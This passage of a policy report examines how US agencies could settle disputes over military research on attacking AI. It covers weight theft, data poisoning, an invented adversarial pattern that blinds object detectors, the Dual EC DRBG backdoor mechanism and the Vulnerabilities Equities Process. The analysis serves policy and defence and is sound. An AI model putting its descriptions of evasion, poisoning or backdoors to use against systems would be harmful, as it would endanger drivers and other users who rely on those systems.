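Congress wanted the Pentagon to build on its existing security frameworks, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how defence contractors protect information. But on 13 July 2026 the Department of War (2026) suspended the scheme's second phase, which was due to begin in November. It wanted to reduce bureaucracy and attract smaller firms. For now, contractors mostly assess their own security, although the department still carries out some assessments. Self-assessment is a poor way to keep out a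 foreign state, because a company may not know which of its weaknesses an expert intruder would find.

A House Armed Services Committee draft of the next defence act includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A Senate bill, available from govinfo, would cover incidents at frontier AI contractors, including the theft of model weights and the poisoning of training data.

### How secure the leading companies are

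Companies disclose little about how well they protect their weights, and their public commitments are hard to compare. AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies' safety plans, reported that Google DeepMind recommended protecting future models at about RAND's level 2 to level 4, depending on what a model could do. The highest level was for models that could do AI research almost without people. The recommendations did not describe what protection the company had achieved.

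Anthropic said it had put its "ASL-3" security standard into effect. The standard was meant to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but not to stop the most sophisticated state-backed attackers. The 3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's.

A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier companies were between levels 2 and 3 and that a few might be starting on level 4, but stressed that no company had said so publicly. If the estimate is still roughly right, a determined state could probably steal a leading model.

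An intruder may not need to steal a model's weights. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic began its limited release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group reportedly reached the model through access given to an outside contractor. The group could use the model while the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes this as perhaps the most significant of several recent incidents at the company. Even perfect protection of the weights would not prevent imitation through ordinary queries, as in the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba.

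A drone that has to work without a connection must carry its model's weights, and an enemy who shoots it down may recover them, however secure the military's data centres are. Encryption and hardware that erases its keys when opened can make extraction harder. Keeping the most valuable models off equipment that the military expects to lose is more reliable, but drones would then have to use a weaker model or depend on a link that the enemy can jam.

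## Which other agencies could oppose this work, and why?

ONR and DARPA look for weaknesses in AI systems, and the military may want to keep some of them secret for use against an opponent. Other US agencies must repair such weaknesses, publish research, set trusted standards or limit weapons. The public record contains no objection from any of them to SABER or to an ONR project on attacking AI, so their likely grounds for objecting have to be inferred from their duties, their statements about AI and two earlier conflicts over cryptography.

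Agencies outside the Department of War cannot cancel an ONR or DARPA programme. They can only withhold something it needs or disclose something the military would rather keep secret.

| Body | Duty | What it could block or delay |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Protect civilian government networks and help protect infrastructure such as power grids | Secrecy about a flaw that someone reports to it |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Spy on foreign communications; protect military and intelligence systems | Publication of research it considers dangerous |
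| National Science Foundation (NSF) | Promote science, partly for national defence | Its share of joint funding; limits on publishing what it pays for |
| NIST, including CAISI | Write security standards for civilian government systems; test AI with companies | Approval of a standard; sharing of test results |
| State Department | Negotiate with other countries; license arms exports | Sharing an attack tool with an ally |
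| Commerce Department | License exports of civilian technology with military uses | Foreigners' access to a model or tool |
| Military weapons lawyers | Check new weapons against the law of war | Purchase or use of a weapon |
| Pentagon's operational test office | Test major weapons under realistic conditions | Full production |

### CISA and the repair of flaws

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, passes researchers' reports of software flaws to the companies that can fix them. It publishes a list of flaws that attackers already exploit and can order civilian agencies to fix them. Its orders do not cover military or intelligence systems. In November 2023, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines urging AI developers to build in security from the start.

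CISA would probably object to any secret that left American systems exposed. Suppose DARPA found a way to mislead a vision model that runs both an enemy's drones and the cranes in American ports. CISA could not make DARPA disclose the weakness. But if an outside researcher reported the same weakness, CISA would normally tell the developer, and a fix could stop the military's attack from working.

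This argument for disclosure is strongest when the flaw can be fixed. A programmer can often fix an ordinary software flaw with a few lines of code, but a retrained model may still fail against a slightly different evasion attack. In that case, disclosure could help attackers more than defenders.

### The NSA's attempt to control cryptography research

The NSA must break other countries' codes and protect America's own, and its use of AI reflects both duties. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), senior NSA officials argued that they needed Anthropic's model Mythos to find and patch weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. Testers were also measuring how well Mythos could hack into highly protected foreign networks.

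Both duties can lead the NSA to favour secrecy, because a published method may help other governments strengthen their codes or attack American ones. The NSA would therefore be more likely to oppose publishing research on attacking AI than the research itself. This is an inference, but the agency took the same position on cryptography around 1980.

*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) traces the conflict to 1975, when a researcher with an NSF grant asked whether only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. NSF's lawyers found no basis for that idea. In May 1977 two NSA representatives visited NSF, and an NSF officer agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for review but said NSF would not accept a recommendation against funding unless the NSA gave reasons.

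That year an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned a professional society that presenting cryptography papers at a symposium might break arms export law. The society went ahead, but professors presented some students' papers so that their universities would provide legal backing. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the papers, and a Senate committee found that the employee had acted alone. The government also issued a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, who could have faced two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. It lifted the order in June 1978 after protests.

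ONR and NSF had also funded the work by Ronald Rivest that led to RSA, an encryption method that later protected much of the internet's commerce. According to an internal NSA history quoted in *Some bits from the 1981 NSA COMSEC Guide*, the NSA had reviewed Rivest's application but missed the threat because the wording was so general. Inman then visited ONR's director to get ONR to commit to coordinating with the NSA.

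In July and August 1980 Inman wrote to NSF about new proposals from Rivest and Leonard Adleman, another of RSA's inventors. The NSA believed that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that both men seek NSA funding instead. NSF's acting director replied publicly that NSF would continue to fund cryptography while coordinating with the NSA.

NSF approved Adleman's grant that December on the condition that he report any result that might need classification and wait up to 60 days for a review before publishing it. MIT, Rivest's university, objected to the wording, partly because it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA at the same time as to other experts. Rivest received a grant in September 1981, after MIT and NSF had agreed on new wording. The NSA meanwhile set up its own programme of unclassified grants, which NSF's director had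 suggested in 1978.

A study group funded by NSF then rejected compulsory review of papers and proposed that authors could choose to send manuscripts to the NSA. Authors who disagreed with the NSA's advice could appeal to a five-member committee. Davida, a member of the group, opposed even this voluntary system, fearing it would become compulsory. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it settled with the authors. It still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

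A contractor for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, proposed a broader test in which officials would weigh civilian cryptography's benefits to the economy and society against any narrower threat to national security. RSA, for example, later protected American businesses, but the NSA might have tried to stop the research if it had understood Rivest's first application.

NSF kept control of its grants because it had its own budget and insisted on hearing reasons. CAISI is in a weaker position because DARPA runs AI Forge, the programme they work on together, and companies own the models that CAISI tests. If DARPA or the NSA asked CAISI to withhold a finding, CAISI could demand reasons and set a deadline, as NSF did.

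The voluntary review of papers would be harder to copy. Wallerstein noted that cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. Research on attacking AI involves far more people, many of them at companies or outside the US.

NSF also has stronger grounds to object now. Under a 1985 presidential policy, the government should control the results of basic research only by classifying them. If DARPA tried to hold back an unclassified AI Forge result, NSF could cite this policy and the programme's commitment to open release. NSF has resisted such pressure before. A cryptographer quoted in the same discussion of the NSA's history recalled that an NSF programme manager refused an NSA request to block the cryptographer's grant in 1996.

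### Dual EC DRBG and trust in NIST

A 2002 law makes NIST responsible for the security standards of government systems outside national security, and directs it to consult agencies such as the NSA. Companies in the US and abroad also use NIST's standards, usually by choice, so its influence depends on trust. It lost some of that trust over a 2006 standard that included Dual EC DRBG, a method of generating random numbers. Computers use random numbers to make encryption keys, so a spy who can predict the numbers can read encrypted messages.

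The NSA supplied the method, as NIST's John Kelsey acknowledged in *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* (2014). It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve whose points can be added together. Adding P to itself s times gives s·P. This is easy to calculate, but nobody has a practical way to work back from s·P to s. The generator stores a secret number s and repeats two steps:

1. Calculate s·Q and output most of the digits of its horizontal coordinate.
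2. Calculate s·P and use its horizontal coordinate as the next secret number.

Whoever chose the points could have picked a number e and set P = e·Q. Anyone who knows e can then use

e·(s·Q) = s·(e·Q) = s·P

to get from one output to the next secret number, and from there to every later output. The generator drops 16 binary digits from each output, so the spy has to try about 65,000 possibilities and check them against the next output. A computer can do this quickly. This is a backdoor in the older sense of a secret way in, rather than one planted in a trained model.

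Two cryptographers had described the backdoor mechanism in a 2005 patent application, according to the archived Wikipedia article *Dual EC DRBG*. Experts publicly questioned the standard from 2007, but Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) reported that about 70 government vendors were still using it in September 2013. That month, *The New York Times* reported from leaked memos that the NSA had become the standard's sole editor and had put a backdoor in it. NIST told people to stop using the algorithm and withdrew it in April 2014.

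Richard George, a former NSA cryptographer, denied that the agency had ever tried to put a backdoor in a NIST method. He told Physics World that a random process had produced the points P and Q (*Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography back door, say scientists*). Outsiders cannot check this by looking at them, because random and deliberately chosen points look alike.

NIST's advisers concluded that the agency had too little expertise in some areas of cryptography and had trusted the NSA too much (Computerworld, *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*, 2014). Physics World quoted an admission that people had asked whether the method had a backdoor, when they should have asked whether it could have one. Laurie (2014), *VCAT report on NIST's process review*, quotes the advisers' recommendation that NIST hire more technical staff and be able to reject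 the NSA's advice.

CAISI is part of NIST, so it faces a similar danger if DARPA or the NSA gives it an AI test or defence. Its own experts would need to work out whether the tool could hide a weakness. AI Forge's open releases would help, but openness was not enough with Dual EC DRBG, which NIST kept as a standard for about seven years after outsiders explained what was wrong with it.

CAISI also depends on companies' willingness to let it test their models. In June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the centre its present role, he told it to make voluntary agreements with AI companies and to work with military and intelligence agencies. A company might stop sharing unreleased models if it suspected, even wrongly, that CAISI was passing details of their weaknesses to people who build attacks. Nothing public suggests that CAISI does this. The risk of losing companies' cooperation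 still gives CAISI a reason to refuse to share some test results with SABER or similar programmes, though this is an inference.

### Diplomats and export controls

The State Department's main stated position on military AI is a political declaration that it launched in February 2023 and that more than 50 countries have endorsed. The declaration calls for legal reviews, testing and human responsibility, but it is not binding and does not ban attacks on AI. Diplomats might still oppose a programme that undermined their negotiations, for example by testing ways to deceive another country's nuclear warning system. This motive is an inference, but the department does have power over arms exports and could delay a licence that a contractor needed to share an attack tool with an ally.

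In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed how quickly export controls can cut off access to a model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic responded by disabling access to both models for everyone.

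Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented and reported doubts about whether it was legal. Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

The controls were aimed at a company, but a similar order could interrupt military research even if Commerce had no objection to that research. DARPA wants projects such as DICE to build on commercial models, and universities employ many foreign researchers.

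### Objectors inside the Department of War

Pentagon policy requires a legal review before the military buys a weapon. The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can aim it at a military target. They would probably approve a printed patch that hides a truck. Poisoning a public dataset would be harder to justify, because hospitals and other civilian users might train models on the same data. An attack that confused a missile's guidance could also send the missile into a town.

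These objections are inferred. Much early research would probably avoid them, as it would the review of autonomous weapons. The lawyers may also have been less free to object since February 2025, when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to replace the services' top uniformed lawyers, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks.

The operational test office has more formal power. By law, a major weapon cannot enter full production until the office has assessed its tests and reported to Congress. The office is also one of SABER's intended users. It would presumably want to report a weakness found in an American drone, but the officials buying the drone might want to avoid delay, and people planning attacks might want to keep the method secret. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half, to 46.

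Security officials can delay university research by checking whether academics have ties to China or other opponents. *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's inspector general had found only two people overseeing these checks for 27,000 research awards. The Pentagon now plans to use AI to screen academics. Former officials and academics warned that the AI could misread research partnerships if people did not make the final decision.

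### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute over limits on the use of Anthropic's model Claude divided the government. The limits would have affected little of the work on attacking AI. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations by January, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

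The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept those on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its limits on Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that might expose the military to spying or sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing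 business with the company.

Many agencies still wanted the technology, especially after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) quotes an unnamed administration official as saying that "every agency except War wants to" use Anthropic. The Energy and Treasury departments help protect the electricity grid and the financial system. Mythos could help them find vulnerabilities in both, and Anthropic's limits on weapons mattered little for that work.

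Two sources told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the NSA was using Mythos too. Its parent, the Department of War, was then arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security, so the dispute also existed within the department. In mid-July the Air Force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by 1 September. Within a month, the contractors learned that they could ignore the instruction for the time being.

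The disagreement became public in September. Lutnick, whose department had restricted Anthropic's models in June, said on 2 September that the company and the government were "in tune together". The next day the Pentagon's Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) found that the Federal Communications Commission had placed orders for Claude in May and July. A law professor told FedScoop that the mixed signals could scare off Anthropic's business partners. The mixed signals might also make other AI companies more cautious about working with CAISI, although there is no public evidence of this yet.

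Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one version of the supply chain label and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic kept secret access to models after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin also pointed out that the government was still discussing sensitive uses of Mythos.

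On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate version of the label by two votes to one. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the defence secretary's job. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by that month, but it is unclear whether it met that date or whether the NSA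 still uses Mythos.

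## How could the government settle conflicts over attacks on AI?

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the closest thing the US has to a procedure for settling these conflicts. Agencies use it to decide whether to disclose a newly found software flaw or keep it for government use. ("Equities" are the agencies' competing stakes.) It was designed for ordinary software and is poorly suited to attacks on AI models. Several newer bodies coordinate AI policy, but none has publicly documented authority to decide whether the military may keep such an attack secret.

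### How the Vulnerabilities Equities Process works

The process dates from about 2010, but the public learned little about it until after a damaging failure. The NSA had kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. In 2017 hackers leaked its tool for exploiting the flaw, and other attackers used the tool in WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers in British hospitals and many other places.

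In November 2017 the White House published a charter, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. Under it, the government discloses a vulnerability by default, "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

Ten bodies sit on the review board: the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense (now War), the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department. Other agencies may join a case if they show they have a stake in it. A White House official directs the process. The NSA runs its secretariat, even though it is often the agency with the most to gain from secrecy.

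A case goes through these steps:

1. An agency learns of a flaw that is both newly discovered and not publicly known. It submits the flaw with a recommendation to disclose or restrict it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other members within one business day.
3. Members have five business days to claim a stake and accept or oppose the recommendation.
4. If anyone objects, experts from the agencies involved have seven business days to look for agreement.
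5. If they fail, the case goes to the board, which meets monthly or sooner if necessary. The board seeks consensus and otherwise votes on a preliminary decision.
6. An agency with a stake can contest that decision, which sends the dispute up through the committees of the National Security Council.
7. If the decision is to disclose, the submitting agency normally tells the software's maker within seven business days. If the board restricts the flaw, it reconsiders the case every year.

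An unopposed case can therefore get from submission to the software's maker in about 13 business days.

The board weighs four groups of questions. Defensive questions include how widely people use the product, how likely an enemy is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. Operational questions cover how valuable the flaw is for spying or military action and whether another method would do. The other two groups concern the damage to relations with industry and with other countries if the government's knowledge of the flaw came out. The board can also choose an option between full disclosure and full secrecy, such as telling allies in confidence, limiting how the government uses the flaw, or giving some users protective advice without describing the flaw.

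Agreements with foreign or private partners can exempt a flaw from a vote, as can "sensitive operations". The details of these exemptions are in a classified annex, but agencies have to tell the board how many flaws they exempted. The charter also excludes poor configuration, misuse of a product's ordinary features, and the discovery that a product has no security features by design.

### What the government has disclosed

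A law passed in December 2019 required annual reports on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gives the first public figures. In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws to software makers or the public. Agencies had submitted 29 for the first time, and the other 10 were from earlier years and had been reconsidered by the Equities Review Board. The government did not know how many of the 39 had since been patched.

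The ten reconsidered cases are decent evidence that the yearly review sometimes changes a decision. But the figures do not give a disclosure rate, because Congress receives the number of flaws submitted and the number excluded from review only in the classified report, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The 39 disclosures would be most of 45 submissions but only about a tenth of 400. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them before disclosing them.

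The process rests on presidential policy, so a president can change it without Congress. A 2017 bill, the PATCH Act, would have written the board into law and made the homeland security secretary its chair, but it did not pass. In 2018 the White House abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator, the official who had directed the process. The charter allows an equivalent official to take over, but it is unclear who that is now. The government does not appear to have published a newer charter.

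### An invented case: a pattern that blinds drones and cars

Suppose a DARPA team finds a printed pattern that stops a family of object detectors from recognising whatever carries it, and that a rival's drones and two million American cars use these detectors. The pattern would protect soldiers in a military truck from the drones, but if it were on a lorry stopped in a motorway lane, a car could fail to recognise the lorry and hit it, killing the car's driver.

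DARPA has no seat on the board, so the Department of War would submit the case, presumably with a recommendation to restrict it. Homeland Security and Commerce would probably object, for the reasons given in the previous section. The Department of Transportation, which regulates car safety, has no permanent seat either, so it might never hear of the pattern unless a member invited it.

The answers to the defensive questions are mixed. Many people rely on the product, and a failure could be fatal. An attacker needs only a printer, not access to the car's computers. But the pattern may not cause a crash by itself, because a car with radar might still brake. Few criminals would gain much from hiding a lorry, although a terrorist or a hostile state might.

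The pattern would have little military value until a war began. The board would also have to consider other ways to hide the truck. RAND's tests, described earlier, suggest that corner reflectors and other old methods sometimes work better than calculated patterns, and they don't endanger cars. If a smoke screen or a decoy hid the truck equally well, the case for keeping the pattern secret would be weak.

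Carmakers would be furious to learn that the government had kept quiet about a deadly fault. Allies whose citizens drive the same cars would also object, and foreign buyers might avoid American vehicles.

### Where the criteria fit badly

The hardest problem is that the flaw may have no patch. Disclosure usually makes sense for software because a patch removes most of the danger. Suppose the pattern succeeds 80 percent of the time against the present detectors. After the makers retrain them, an attacker who knows the method can adapt the pattern and still succeed 30 percent of the time. Suppose also that an attacker has a 10 percent chance each year of discovering the method independently. Multiplying the chance that an attacker knows the method by the chance that it works gives a rough measure of risk for the first year:

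| Choice | Chance an attacker knows the method | Chance it works | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it secret | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Publish it, and makers retrain | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| Tell only the makers, who retrain | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Publish an ordinary software flaw, with a good patch | 100% | 2% | 2% |

Publication is clearly the safest choice if there is a good patch and the most dangerous if there isn't. Without a good patch, telling the makers in confidence is slightly better than silence. (The 20 percent allows for leaks from the makers.) The answer also changes with time. By the fifth year, the chance that an attacker has found the method independently reaches about 41 percent, so the risk from secrecy is about 33 percent, higher than the risk from publication. A yearly review would therefore matter more for AI than for software. All of these numbers are invented, and the sums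 leave out the pattern's military value. The board would need real estimates of the same quantities, but nobody has a reliable way to make them.

The board also cannot easily establish which products the pattern affects. A software flaw belongs to particular versions of a particular program, but an adversarial pattern made for one model often fools others, sometimes from companies that have never shared code. If the team tried 20 other detectors and the pattern fooled 12, the true share of detectors it fools could lie between about 36 and 81 percent, even if the 20 were a random sample. The government might have to tell dozens of companies about the pattern, some of them in the rival's country. If the detectors all derive from one free model, telling its maintainers could amount to telling the rival.

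The pattern may not qualify for review. The charter covers weaknesses in information systems, and a detector is part of one. But a Pentagon lawyer could argue that the detector isn't broken, because it calculates what its designers built it to calculate. The exclusion for products without security features by design might also apply, because few commercial detectors have any defence against such patterns. A plan to use the pattern in a military operation could fall under the classified exemption.

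Using the attack also reveals it more readily than exploiting most software flaws does. An intruder can exploit a software flaw for years without the victim noticing, but anyone can photograph a pattern on a truck. The military might benefit for a few weeks before the rival retrained its drones, while drivers would be exposed from the day the photographs appeared. A sensible decision to restrict the pattern would therefore include a plan to warn carmakers as soon as the military used it.

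### Proposals to change the process

In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, who directed cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, argue that the present process for deciding which software flaws to keep must change because AI will uncover so many. They are writing about flaws that AI finds, not flaws in AI, but volume would be a problem for both. A board that spent half an hour on each of 1,000 flaws a month would need 500 hours of meetings.

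No detailed public proposal for reviewing attacks on AI models appears to exist. The invented case suggests that a review board would need to consider methods of attack rather than single examples, because a program can generate endless adversarial images. Since a patch may never arrive, the remedy could instead be a second sensor, a warning to operators or a limit on where people use the model. The board's secretariat would also notify the agency that regulates each affected industry, whether or not that agency has a permanent seat.

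The military could object that this would slow down red teams. A team like SABER's may find many weaknesses in a week, most of them specific to one American vehicle, and reviewing each one with nine other bodies would waste time and spread secrets. Requiring a review only for methods that also work on a widely used civilian model would meet much of this objection, although somebody would have to test whether they do.

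Critics of secrecy worry instead that a formal review would make hoarding attacks look respectable. The published figures would not reassure them, because those figures omit how many flaws the government kept. Academics publish most new attacks on AI, and the charter applies only to flaws that are not publicly known, so a review would probably deal with fairly few secret methods. That would make it more manageable but less important to AI security as a whole.

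### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

A recent case tested how well the government and AI companies could coordinate over a flaw with no simple patch. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

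The companies told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings internally and are strengthening safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks on common cryptography.

Three days earlier, on 2 December, the NSA had told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods because AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Hale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Operators already faced a 1 January deadline under the NSA's existing timetable (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Eight technology companies backed the NSA's call.

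The government's public message was confused. The NSA's notice described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office jointly said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

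Both statements could be true. A foreign intelligence service can record encrypted military messages now and read them once it has a working attack, so even a distant threat is urgent for information that must stay secret for decades. It matters much less for a card payment. But the agencies did not explain this to the public, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply that week.

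On 5 December the government and the companies coordinated better. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the White House circulated the companies' statement together with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The paper presents this as an effort to avoid repeating the chaotic warnings from earlier in the week.

It is unclear whether the equities board reviewed the weaknesses. The charter applies whenever the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw, so a company's report could trigger it, but an agreement with the companies could also have exempted the findings. The NSA had an obvious conflict of interest, because a weakness in common cryptography could help it read foreign messages. It chose to issue a warning, at least in general terms, but the companies are withholding the dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long it had known.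 Nothing public suggests that it used the weaknesses before then.

This case was easier than the invented one for several reasons. NIST had already published replacement methods, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. Only two companies are known to have made the discovery, and both were willing to cooperate. Carmakers, by contrast, would have no replacement ready for a detector that a pattern can blind, so a vague warning would alarm drivers without making clear what anybody should do. The warning in this case also alerted every rival laboratory that there was something to find, and a warning about an attack on AI would do the same.

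### Bodies that could coordinate this work

| Body | Published powers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing taskforce | Coordinates tests of AI models across agencies | Created in 2024; present activity unclear |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Advises military and intelligence users and defence companies | Created in 2023; present activity unclear |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Proposes policy within the Pentagon | Due by April 2026; unclear whether it has met |
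| Model reviews under the June 2026 order | Asks companies to let the government assess models before release | In effect, but voluntary |
| Gold Eagle | Coordinates the repair of software flaws that AI finds | Launched in July 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates federal AI policy; formal powers not published | Active |

CAISI's Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce began with members from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. This gave it the range of expertise to judge whether an attack on a military model would also work on a civilian one. But it was set up to run tests, and it cannot order DARPA to disclose a result or a company to fix a model.

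The NSA's AI Security Center gives advice on protecting AI in national security systems and the defence industry. A 2022 presidential memorandum lets the NSA's director issue binding instructions to operators of national security systems. Neither the centre's remit nor the director's authority covers civilian cars. The NSA might also want to use an attack that the centre is trying to defend against.

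Congress created the AI Futures Steering Committee in the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, which deals with the Pentagon's long-term policy on advanced AI, including what opponents may develop. It could settle a dispute between DARPA and the operational test office, but could not fairly settle one with CISA, NIST or the State Department, because they have no vote on it.

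President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), deals more with companies' models than with military research. According to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026), it asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release. Mullick's *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks* (2026) reports that it also creates classified benchmarks for advanced models. These reviews could give officials early knowledge of a model's weaknesses, so deciding who may use that knowledge becomes more urgent. Participation is voluntary, and a company could decline if it feared that military attackers would learn its model's weaknesses.

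The White House launched Gold Eagle in July to speed up the discovery, ranking and repair of flaws that AI finds, according to *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said that the government's promises were overblown, but that the scheme could help organisations decide what to fix first. Gold Eagle is designed to get flaws repaired, so it could carry a warning to carmakers once the equities board had decided to send one.

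Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its other named members are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. It reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Trump did not say what powers it would have, as The News International reported the next day in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

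Clayton's part in the December announcement shows that the force's leader can at least coordinate public statements. Access to the president may give the force more influence than any formal power would. But its named members include senior intelligence and defence officials and nobody from CISA, NIST or the State Department. Those three agencies are the most likely to object, and they would have to rely on others to make their case.

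### A lead agency, a joint board or the White House

The government could give one agency the final say, let a board of agencies decide, or send disputes to the White House.

A *lead agency* would be the fastest option, and everybody would know whom to ask. Choosing one is difficult, partly because each candidate would have a stake in the cases it decided. The NSA understands both attack and defence, but its record in cryptography suggests that it would lean towards secrecy. CISA would lean towards repair and knows less about how useful an attack would be in a war. CAISI has the technical expertise to judge how far an attack carries over to other models, but it depends on the goodwill of companies and has no authority over the military.

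A *joint board* lets each side hear and challenge the other's estimates. In the invented case, the Pentagon might overstate the pattern's military value and Commerce might overstate the danger to drivers, but each would have reason to expose the other's exaggeration. A board is slower and cannot handle thousands of cases. It also works only if agencies submit their findings, so the classified exemptions weaken it, as does a secretariat that belongs to one of the members with the most at stake.

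*White House arbitration* can bind both the Pentagon and civilian departments, which no agency can do. It suits rare cases with high stakes, such as an attack that might confuse a nuclear warning system. But senior officials have little time and may decide for political reasons. Their orders also do not always settle the matter. After Trump told agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, the NSA reportedly used one anyway, and other agencies later bought more.

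The 2017 process looks like the best starting point for AI because it already combines a board with an appeal to the White House. It would need a lead agency for routine work. CAISI, for instance, could test whether a military attack also works against common civilian models and send the board only the attacks that do. A civilian agency could run the secretariat for these cases. Appeals would need a deadline, because the attack stays secret during a dispute and delay therefore favours the side that wants secrecy.

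The value of a board to settle these conflicts depends on how often military attacks also work on civilian models. If they rarely do, the Pentagon can settle most cases internally and a board would mainly cause delay. But if many attacks carry over, the Pentagon would be deciding alone about risks to people outside it. SABER could provide some of the first evidence by trying its successful attacks on commercial detectors, but its published plan does not include this test.

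## Does research on attacking AI make it safer or more dangerous?

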